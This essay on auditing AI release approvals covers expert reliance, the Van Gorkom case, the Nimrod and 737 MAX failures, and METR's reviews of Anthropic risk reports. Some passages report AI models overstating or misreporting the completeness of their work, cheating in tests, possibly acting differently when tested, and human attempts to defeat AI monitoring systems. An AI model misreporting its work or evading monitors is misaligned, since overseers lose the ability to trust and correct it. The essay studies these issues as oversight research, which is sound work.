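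She can count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, why this can mislead her. What matters is how much more likely a second expert is to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

P(second agrees | first says "safe", and it is safe) ÷ P(second agrees | first says "safe", and it isn't)

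Suppose the vice-president starts with even odds that the assistant is safe. The head is three times as likely to call a safe assistant safe as an unsafe one, so his recommendation raises the probability to 75 per cent. His deputy agrees with him 95 per cent of the time whether he is right or wrong, so the deputy's agreement leaves the probability at 75 per cent. Ten more deputies like the first wouldn't change it either. An outside tester who ran separate tests agrees with the head 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 45 per cent when he is wrong, so the tester's agreement raises the probability to about 86 per cent. A recommendation with eight signatures may therefore be no stronger evidence than one with a single signature, and the approver should ask which of the eight looked at anything the others hadn't.

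The approver can ask other specialists what they think of the two experts, or look at the experts' qualifications. Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, since the people who award them are confirming that the holder shares their methods and basic beliefs. Such agreement is unreliable if the whole field shares a mistake. AI evaluation is a young field without a widely recognised licence like an accountant's, so a doctorate may show only that the head of evaluations was once good at a related subject.

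An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might have sponsored studies mainly of their better drugs. The vice-president can ask whether either expert's bonus depends on the launch date. The answer helps less if both experts own shares in the company. Goldman also warns that a novice will find it hard to detect a bias that everybody in a field shares.

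Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can sometimes check later what only an expert can assess today. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will reach their town, but on the day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, the vice-president can compare what the head of evaluations predicted before earlier releases with what customers reported afterwards.

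The head's past predictions are useful evidence only if they were specific. If serious accidents are rare, somebody who calls every model safe will almost always be right. Goldman similarly notes that a lucky guess can answer a yes-or-no question but is unlikely to pick the right answer out of thousands. It is more informative if the head wrote that customers would report between 20 and 40 unwanted deletions in the first three months, and they reported 31. A company with two or three major releases a year will still take a long time to build a useful record.

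Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He thinks novices can sometimes have good grounds for preferring one expert but often lack the information they need, and he gives the example of jurors, who can't look up the track records of expert witnesses. A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about whether a novice can reliably reach a better justified judgement. An approver has more power than a juror because she can demand the records and call in another expert. But Goldman assumes that the novice is choosing between experts who disagree, and an approver often isn't. If a single team tested the model and she receives a single recommendation, she has nothing to compare it with unless she asks for a second opinion.

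### A company sold after a twenty-minute talk

Company directors have the same difficulty when they approve deals they couldn't have analysed themselves. The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, which leased railway wagons. In September 1980 he asked the investor Jay Pritzker to buy it for $55 a share. Pritzker agreed to the price and wanted the board's answer within three days.

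Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on a Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no documents in front of them, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. He didn't tell them that he had suggested the price himself, or that he had based it on how much debt the company's cash flow could support rather than on what the company was worth. After about two hours the directors approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, before he or any other director had read it.

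The trial judge found that the directors had been sufficiently informed, but a majority of the Supreme Court disagreed and held that they had been grossly negligent. The outside directors were four chief executives and a former dean of a business school, but the court didn't accept their experience as a substitute for information about this sale. It also refused to count what they learned in the months after they approved it.

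The directors said they had relied on their officers. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely on officers or outside experts. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) sets out the conditions for relying on an expert: the directors must believe the advice was within the expert's professional competence, the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care, and the directors must rely on the advice in good faith.

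The court found nothing that the Trans Union directors could properly have relied on. Van Gorkom's talk didn't count as a report, because he didn't know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing. The finance chief, Donald Romans, had told the board that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, but his study examined whether a buyer could finance a purchase with borrowed money, not what the company was worth. The court held that a report protects directors who rely on it only if it is relevant to the decision and deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance".

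The judges noted that no director had asked Romans why he placed $55 at the bottom of his range, why he had done the study, whether the board could see it, or whether his department could value the company in the remaining 36 hours. A director needs no training in finance to ask these questions, and Romans's answers would have exposed the problem. The court didn't require the board to hire an outside valuer, and it accepted that directors may rely on their own managers' valuation in the right circumstances.

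An approver without technical depth can judge whether the people who brief her have relevant knowledge and evidence. A product manager who hasn't read the evaluation report can't give her a reliable account of it. A study of how often a coding assistant finishes its tasks isn't evidence about how often it deletes files, even if the study's author is competent. A specialist in cyberattacks may understand a test on biological weapons no better than she does. She should be able to say why she thought each adviser was qualified to answer the specific question she asked them, and she should ask more questions when somebody is hurrying her.

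The court's questions in this case are more useful to an auditor than its ruling on damages. Section 141(e) is written for directors, so a vice-president who approves a release can't assume that it protects her. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, this is the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care, and a court probably wouldn't do so on the same facts today. The State of Delaware says that its courts step in only when directors depart drastically from what a careful person would do, and that a company's charter can exempt them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. An approver could therefore meet the legal standard and still have done too little to count as having reviewed the evidence.

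### Who should decide instead

One remedy is to require approvers with technical training, who can judge whether a null result means anything and are harder to impress with a confident summary. The usual objection is that people with this training are often close to the product. They may have helped build the model, or may want to run the next research programme that its revenue will pay for. Someone who spent a year making the assistant safer will also tend to read an ambiguous result as a success. A company can reduce this problem by choosing an expert from outside the product team, though there may be few to choose from.

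Technical training also covers less than it seems to. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. Each was an expert but relied on the others much as a layperson would. A release packet may include tests on cyberattacks, biology, deception and software reliability. An approver with a doctorate in machine learning is a novice in at least one of these areas, and may be less ready than a lawyer to admit it.

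Another remedy is to keep the lay approver and give her a second opinion from an adviser who is independent of the evaluators and the product team. The adviser needs access to the transcripts, time to read them, and a reporting line that bypasses the product's managers. Without these, the adviser will probably repeat what the evaluators concluded, and their agreement will add almost no evidence. The approver must also consult the adviser. Trans Union had an investment bank with a specialist who knew the company, but the directors never considered adjourning to consult him. If the adviser and the evaluators disagree, the approver will know that there is something to resolve, though she faces Goldman's problem again in resolving it.

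A company could instead let the experts decide and leave the executive accountable for the result. They would understand the evidence, but they would also be deciding how much risk to accept in return for the product's benefits, which their training doesn't qualify them to do. The executive might tolerate answering for their decisions until an expensive delay, and then start influencing them in private, which an auditor would find hard to trace. The arrangement works better if the experts decide only whether the evidence is good enough, and the executive then decides whether to release.

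For most releases, adding an independent adviser is probably the best use of effort, because the adviser can catch faults that a lay approver can't see, while someone accountable still makes the decision about risk. A technical approver is easier to justify when the sign-off depends almost entirely on a null result, such as a finding that a model can't help make a biological weapon. A mistake in that finding could be catastrophic, and a layperson is very unlikely to spot it.

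### Assessing competence without an examination

Auditors already have to consider whether a reviewer is competent when they test the design of a review, as Practice Alert No. 11 advises. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) similarly stresses that people who review audit work must be qualified, have enough time and be sceptical. But an auditor who gives a vice-president a written test on evaluation methods will get little cooperation, and may only learn how well the vice-president remembers definitions.

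The auditor should start with a recent sign-off packet and, with a specialist's help, list the judgements that somebody had to make before the release. The auditor then asks the approver which ones she made herself, which she delegated, and to whom. Suppose there were twelve. She made seven, including whether all the required tests were there and whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and delegated four to the head of evaluations. Nobody considered the twelfth, which was whether 50 backup runs were enough. She needs to be competent only at the seven, and to have had good reasons for trusting the head of evaluations with the four.

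The auditor can check how the approver handled the judgements she made herself in earlier packets, such as whether she noticed when testers had left out a required test. The auditor can also ask her to explain a past decision in ordinary language, including what a worse result would have looked like. Jargon is a poor sign of understanding, for the same reason that Goldman distrusts a smooth performance. An approver who says "they tried for three days and it never got out, but I don't know if three days is long" understands a null result better than one who says that elicitation was robust.

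The auditor can also ask the evaluators, separately and in confidence, what the approver tends to misunderstand and whether they have ever had to correct her after a meeting. They may flatter her or criticize her out of resentment, so specific incidents are better evidence than general opinions. The approver's CV is useful mainly for finding gaps in her experience. If she has never worked in biology, the auditor asks who advised her on the biological tests, why she chose that person, and whether she could have found out if the advice was bad.

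How well an approver knows her own limits is especially revealing. She can seek help with what she took on trust if she can list it accurately, but she won't ask if she believes she assessed the whole packet herself when a specialist can see that she didn't. Engineers can make this mistake as easily as lawyers.

The auditor should report the result for each task instead of calling the approver competent or incompetent overall. For the coding assistant, the auditor might find that the vice-president could identify missing tests and changed limits but relied on the head of evaluations to judge whether the tests were hard enough, and that nobody independent of him advised her on that question. That is a fault in the design of the approval, which the company can correct without replacing her.

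## How to verify technical review done by others

The vice-president's reliance on the head of evaluations may still have been reasonable. Once the auditor has listed the judgements she delegated, the remaining step is to find out whether the people who made them did the work properly and whether their doubts reached her.

An approver delegates legitimately if someone else does the task, she stays answerable for the result, and, before signing, she could have justified relying on that person. People can easily lose track of who is answerable. Suppose the coding assistant deletes a customer's backups, and the vice-president says the evaluators told her it was safe. The evaluators reply that they only reported the numbers and that deciding what the numbers meant was her job. Both may be telling the truth as they understood it, but then nobody judged whether 50 backup runs were enough. An auditor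 can discover this before an accident by asking each side separately who made that judgement.

The approver's reasons for trusting a reviewer's work should be specific to the person and the task. She might know that the head of evaluations ran the tests for four earlier releases, that he doesn't report to the product manager, and that an outside specialist reread some of his transcripts last month. If her only reason is that he holds the job, she is relying on the judgment of whoever hired him.

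### The financial auditors' rule

Outside auditors often use tests that a company's internal audit staff have already done. Under the standards explained in the PCAOB's 2013 alert, how much they can use those tests depends on how competent and objective the staff are and on the risk at stake. Staff are less objective if they report to the manager whose work they are testing. If a control is complex, requires a lot of judgement or guards against a specific fraud, the auditor should make little or no use of other people's tests.

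The auditor must test some of the staff's work even when the staff are good and the risk is low. PCAOB inspectors described an audit team that relied on internal audit's tests of controls over revenue without repeating any of them. Nobody had documented what the internal auditors tested, when, or how thoroughly, so the team had no basis for judging whether the tests were good.

For the coding assistant, the vice-president could accept a junior tester's count of misspelt menu items after glancing at a few. She would need to check much more before accepting the same tester's finding that the assistant can't escape its test environment, because that finding depends on judgement and a mistake could cause serious harm.

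The rule doesn't fully apply to a lay approver. A financial auditor who distrusts internal audit can do the tests herself, but the vice-president can't, so as the risk rises, she has to find a second specialist to test the first one's work.

### Medicines, bank models and company accounts

In the European Union, a drug manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a named individual, the Qualified Person, has certified it. Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing rules lets other people do most of the checking, including whether problems with the batch were properly investigated. But the Qualified Person must have continuing assurance that relying on them is justified. If another company's audit of a factory has findings that could seriously affect the product's quality, the Qualified Person should know the outcome before certifying the batch.

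An approver's reasons for trusting a reviewer last year may no longer hold. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they test a control in September but report on its condition in December. According to the PCAOB, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough if the risk is low, the September test was thorough and found no problems, the gap is short, and nothing important has changed. If an outside adviser approved the test methods for an AI assistant in March and the developers gave the assistant new tools in May, the adviser would need to review the methods again before a June release.

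Someone approving a new AI model has to take more on trust than a Qualified Person certifying a batch of medicine, because the batch is supposed to match a specification that regulators have already approved and the model has no such specification.

Banks rely on mathematical models that most of their directors couldn't check. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They wrote that this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. An auditor should check whether regulators have replaced the guidance before citing it as a current requirement.

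Influence is a useful addition to the financial auditors' rule. An expert, independent reviewer with access to every file still makes no difference if nobody acts on their objections. An auditor can check what happened to each of the reviewer's last ten objections. If the testers changed nothing in response, either all ten objections were mistaken or the reviewer lacks influence, and somebody should be able to explain which.

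The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally. They must also certify that they have designed controls to bring them material information from others in the company. Under a similar rule for AI deployments, an approver who never heard about a failed test would have to explain why her company had no reliable way of telling her.

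Many companies support these two signatures with a chain of internal certificates, although the Act doesn't require one. Each division head signs a statement for the finance chief, relying on statements from managers further down. The chain identifies who is responsible for each part of the accounts, and having to sign may prompt someone to mention a problem. But if the certificate covers only what the signer knows, a manager who has looked at nothing can sign it truthfully. For an AI release, a better certificate would state which results the signer examined, what they left unchecked, and which problems remain.

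### What a briefing has to contain

In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), the Court of Appeal in England considered what officials must tell a minister. Traders challenged a government ban on kava-kava, a herbal product linked to liver damage, arguing that officials had failed to tell the minister about relevant expert opinion. They lost, but Lord Justice Sedley rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever the department's officials know. The minister had to know enough to make an informed decision, but not everything in the file.

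The court's reasoning helps an auditor answer the common defence that the company knew about a weakness because its experts did. For the sign-off, the approver must have known about it. An auditor can list what the experts knew on the day of the sign-off and ask whether a sensible approver would have needed each item missing from the briefing. For example, the approver would need to know about a crash that ended a quarter of the runs, but not about a misspelt heading.

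### From the test log to the approver

To map the chain, the auditor chooses a sentence that mattered to the approver's decision and traces it back to the raw results. At each step, the auditor records who wrote the document, what material they had, and what they changed. For a later round of tests on the coding assistant, the chain might look like this.

| Document | What it contained about backups |
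|---|---|
| Test log | 50 runs, of which 12 crashed early; no deletions in the other 38 |
| Evaluation report | No deletions in 50 runs, though some ended early |
| Advisory group's recommendation | No deletions, in a fairly small test |
| Vice-president's briefing | Backup testing found no deletions |

Each writer made a small cut that seemed reasonable, and the last sentence is literally true. But with no deletions in 38 complete runs, the true deletion rate could plausibly be as high as 7 or 8 per cent. The vice-president couldn't have worked this out from her briefing, and she had no reason to ask.

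Small losses at each hand-off add up. If a caveat has a 90 per cent chance of being passed on at each of three hand-offs, and the hand-offs are independent, it reaches the approver 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the testers recorded ten such caveats, each passed on independently of the others, all ten reach the approver only about 4 per cent of the time.

Writers tend to cut the same points, such as those that are hard to explain or might delay the launch. Suppose that half the caveats always survive, while the awkward half have a 0.8 chance of surviving each hand-off. The average chance at the first hand-off is 0.9. After three hand-offs, about 76 per cent of all caveats reach the approver, slightly more than the 73 per cent that would if every caveat had a 0.9 chance each time. However, only 51 per cent of the awkward ones reach the approver.

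A second route to the approver can help more than careful editing. Raising a caveat's chance of surviving each hand-off from 0.9 to 0.95 would get 86 per cent of caveats through. If the chance stayed at 0.9 but the testers also sent their own list directly to the vice-president, and she had a 0.9 chance of taking in each item, she would miss a caveat by both routes less than 3 per cent of the time, again assuming independence. The list has to be short, or she will stop reading it.

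Tracing the approver's sentence back to the log can reveal a caveat that somebody weakened, but may miss one that somebody removed. So the auditor also works upwards, listing every caveat, excluded run and objection in the lowest-level documents and looking for each one in the documents above. Somebody may have had a good reason to omit one, for example if a new test resolved it. The auditor asks who decided to leave it out and whether that person understood it.

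Dissents are harder to trace than caveats because people may withdraw them before the final document, but drafts and comments often preserve them. The auditor can also ask each evaluator privately what they expected the approver to know that isn't in the approval packet.

### Independence, access and a sample

The auditor finds out who chose each reviewer, who sets their pay, and whether they helped build or test what they reviewed. The auditor also finds out what each reviewer could see and how long they had. A reviewer who received only the evaluation report can judge whether its argument makes sense, but not whether it matches the test log. If three people endorsed the report but saw nothing else, none of them has checked its results against the log.

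The auditor then has a specialist repeat part of the review. Suppose the evaluators labelled 480 of the assistant's runs as safe. The specialist rereads 60 of these, chosen at random, without seeing any explanation of the labels. If 24 of the 480 labels are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 4 per cent, but if only five are wrong, it is about 50 per cent. Sixty runs are enough to expose careless labelling but not to rule out a few serious mistakes.

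As well as randomly chosen runs, the specialist should read the runs that crashed and those that the evaluators argued about or relabelled. If an error turns up, the auditor needs to find out whether it was a slip or came from a rule that the evaluators applied to every run.

### An adviser who hadn't read the reports

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod several years earlier. BAE Systems did most of the analysis, a ministry project team was responsible for accepting the safety case, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk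 and prevented the loss.

BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company still presented the work as finished and didn't tell the ministry's team how much remained. The head of that team had left the project largely to a relatively junior official, with too little supervision, and the team didn't read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading any of the reports, and had sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry was to accept the work.

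On paper, the safety case had passed through three organisations, one of them independent of the other two. QinetiQ employed many capable engineers and hadn't done BAE Systems' analysis, so an auditor who checked only competence and independence might have been satisfied. The auditor would have learned far more by asking QinetiQ's representative to open a report and explain one hazard.

The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed it was safe anyway. They then treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. An AI developer whose last six releases caused no serious harm could easily fall into the same habit.

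A lay approver might have caught the problem by asking how many hazards were still open. She could have seen that 40 per cent was a strange figure for a finished job without knowing anything about fuel pipes. But she would have needed to hear the true figure, which the people presenting the work hadn't volunteered.

### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the technical checking to employees of the manufacturers, so Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

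Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development so it could also act at low speeds. Some FAA staff who needed to know about the change didn't hear about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to recognise what the system could do to the aircraft.

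The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) investigated what the delegates, Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA, had known. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several delegates knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegates, about four in ten respondents reported undue pressure.

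Delegation alone is too simple an explanation. The FAA had delegated for decades while flying became much safer, and it could never have hired enough engineers to check everything. Manufacturers' engineers understand their aircraft better than an outsider could. But the financial auditors' rule would have required the FAA to rely on those engineers less as MCAS became riskier, and the agency couldn't apply such a rule to a change it hadn't properly understood.

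An AI developer can limit each delegated approval to what the reviewer examined. Suppose a security specialist approves a coding assistant that can only read customers' files. If engineers later let it delete files, the approval lapses and the specialist is asked to review the change. The auditor checks the list of changes since each review against the list of reviewers who were told about them.

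### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes arguments about the risks of its models. These reviews are among the best public examples of somebody checking technical review at an AI company, although the reports aren't sign-offs and some of the reviews appeared well after the models were released.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic named the four people who wrote it and the two who reviewed it internally, so an outsider can see whom to ask about it.

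METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually wide access. Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests, and let METR interview employees. It also completed an "assurance checklist", in which it was asked to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. An approver could ask her own evaluators the same question.

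METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. An auditor who saw only the published version would underestimate how many issues METR found and how many the internal review missed.

#### How five doubtful answers became none

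Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 contains a real example of a caveat weakening as it moves up a chain. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher if given better tools within three months. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed it could.

METR compared that sentence with the model's system card in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Three employees had originally answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

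That correction was slightly wrong too. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never given a direct answer that ruled out the replacement. METR had also learned that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. So the survey had found that, after follow-up, 15 of 16 employees thought the chance was less than even. An employee who put it at 45 per cent would have counted among those who didn't believe it.

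The episode shows that an outside reviewer can pass on a mistake too. METR found this one only because it looked again and got more detail from Anthropic, and even then it saw just summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it couldn't check this directly.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. An auditor would still want to know why Anthropic's internal reviewers hadn't caught it. In a similar case, an audit firm's own specialist found that a company's valuations rested on unsupported assumptions, and the company corrected its accounts. The PCAOB criticised the audit team for never considering why the company's controls had missed the error.

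#### Agreeing for other reasons

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science.

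Someone approving Opus 4.6 before its release couldn't have known how the months after it would go. If a later packet contained only the sentence "METR agrees that the risk is very low", the sentence would be accurate, but an approver would probably read it as an endorsement of Anthropic's evidence. When a briefing cites an outside reviewer's agreement, the auditor should find out what the reviewer agreed with, on what grounds, and whether those grounds existed at sign-off.

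METR also doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch every kind of misbehaviour, since a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task, was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected faults in the other experiments. An auditor who finds an error during reperformance should likewise worry more about undetected errors elsewhere, even if the error made the model look more dangerous than it was.

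#### What the company could withhold

For its reviews of Opus 4.6, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information and veto publication. There is no sign that Anthropic misused this power. METR reworded its description of one minor issue in its March review to reveal less about training, and reported no redactions in its next review. But readers can't learn about a review that a company has vetoed, so the published reviews may give too favourable an impression of the arrangement. METR wants future agreements to allow only redaction.

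METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which the companies had no right to approve the report, though METR cautioned that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for its evaluations and research. A reviewer that depends on a company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

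A review can also lose a finding when the company corrects its report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section, one written before Anthropic's expected corrections and one that accounts for them, and it recommends the original. An auditor should ask for the first complete version of every review, because it is the best record of what the company's own process missed.

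In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). METR's *Updates* lists reviews dated 20 October and 5 November of two sections of the August report.

In a separate study, also released on 5 November, METR examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees over about 11 weeks, and also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as accepting that the redactions make it harder for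 others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

That may be a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't apply to an approver inside Anthropic. If she relied on a review like this, the auditor should check that she could read the unredacted version, including whatever METR's researchers disagreed about.

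Reviewers can learn things by attacking a safeguard that they wouldn't learn by reading about it. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported similar work at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If a packet depends heavily on monitoring, the approver should ask whether anyone independent has tried to get past it.

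### When the delegate is an AI system

Developers now use AI systems to run evaluations, grade the answers, read transcripts and draft summaries. An approver who relies on this work should have grounds for doing so, as she would if a person had done it. But she can't hold an AI system answerable, so a named person has to adopt each AI-written judgement as their own. The auditor asks that person what they checked before adopting it.

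Such systems are useful because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced during tests. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A human team would have had to rely on a small sample.

An AI system's objectivity is in doubt when it reviews a model from its own family. In some of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did most of the grading. The two models may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weak evidence. For important reviews, METR recommends using several different models and, ideally, having people verify their judgements.

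A summary can also hide gaps in an automated review. Anthropic used an AI system to scan Opus 4.6's training tasks for any that might reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. The check substantially reduced METR's concern. Without it, those tasks would have gone unexamined, and a summary saying "we scanned the training tasks" would not have revealed the gap.

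Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, produced by ten language models, against the originals. Most of the models tended to overgeneralise, for example by presenting a result about one study's participants as if it applied to everyone. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

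Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a fluent report can still overstate what it describes. METR observed that Opus 4.6 often excused incomplete work in its reasoning, describing a problem as "directionally correct" or unlikely to matter much. ITmedia reports that in Anthropic's tests a later model, Mythos 5, behaved in ways that could mislead users and evaluators about the quality and completeness of its work. If a company has such a model test software, write up the results and summarise them for the approver, every document in the packet could contain the same overstatement.

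An auditor can measure how well the company's own summariser works. The auditor takes 20 old packets for which specialists have listed a total of 200 important caveats, has the AI system summarise each packet, and counts the caveats that the summaries state clearly enough to affect a decision. If the count is 170, the summariser has kept 85 per cent, which might be no worse than a tired employee would manage. The auditor then reads the other 30. If 22 of them concern tests that crashed or never ran, the company learns that its summaries are likely to leave out that kind of caveat in future.

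The independence assumption in the chain calculation is especially weak when the same AI system writes every summary. Three people summarising a packet in turn will probably differ in what they think is unimportant, but a single system may give low priority to the same kind of caveat each time, and again for the next release. Using a different system at one stage may help, but it is safer for the evaluators to write the list of caveats themselves and send it to the approver unedited, alongside any AI summary.

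## Who can audit an AI sign-off and what they can conclude

To detect a caveat that was dropped or a review that took six minutes, an auditor needs the evidence packet, the access logs, the meeting minutes and an hour or two with the approver. Most people who assess AI companies get none of these.

| Assessor | Evidence packet | Access logs | Minutes | Approver in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater using public documents | No | No | No | No |
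| Internal auditor | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Third-party auditor | If the contract allows | If the contract allows | If the contract allows | If the contract allows |
| Embedded assessor | Probably most of it | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Possibly |
| Regulator | Mostly summaries, unless it investigates | Only if it investigates | Only if it investigates | Only if it investigates |
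| Public audit office | The government's, but not the developer's | The government's | The government's | The official who approved the system's use |

### Judging from published documents

Anyone can read the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit involvement, and the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

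Companies could fill some of these gaps without new research. A company that copied the best governance commitments its peers had already made would score 75 per cent on governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

But the scores measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. The level of detail in a company's framework doesn't show whether its approver reads the evidence before signing. A rater can suggest questions for an auditor to ask on the first day but can't reach a finding about a particular sign-off.

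### Auditors on the company's own staff

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work she examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls), and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to be the cheapest and to delay releases least. They also expect these audits to go out of date most slowly, because companies change their decision-making structures less often than their models.

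That is encouraging, but it applies better to the design of a sign-off than to its operation. The rule that a vice-president approves releases may stay the same for three years, but the auditor still has to check for each release whether she reviewed the packet.

Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. To audit a sign-off, they mainly need interviews and ordinary records such as policies, reports and minutes. They need test logs and code only when they trace a result back to its source.

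Internal auditors can lack independence. If the chief executive approves releases and also controls the auditor's budget and pay, the auditor has good reason to be lenient. Reporting to the board helps only if the board will protect an auditor who criticises the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues note that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. One option they favour is for a chief audit executive inside the company to bring in outside specialists.

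### The four AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit alone too close to the company to reassure outsiders. They propose that independent organisations audit AI companies at one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in the conclusions. Some of the authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits. The paper's cost estimates are the authors' own, and they describe them as very uncertain.

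| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees of release decisions | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organisation chart, the company's written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
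| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Major decisions as people make them; internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders started investing soon.

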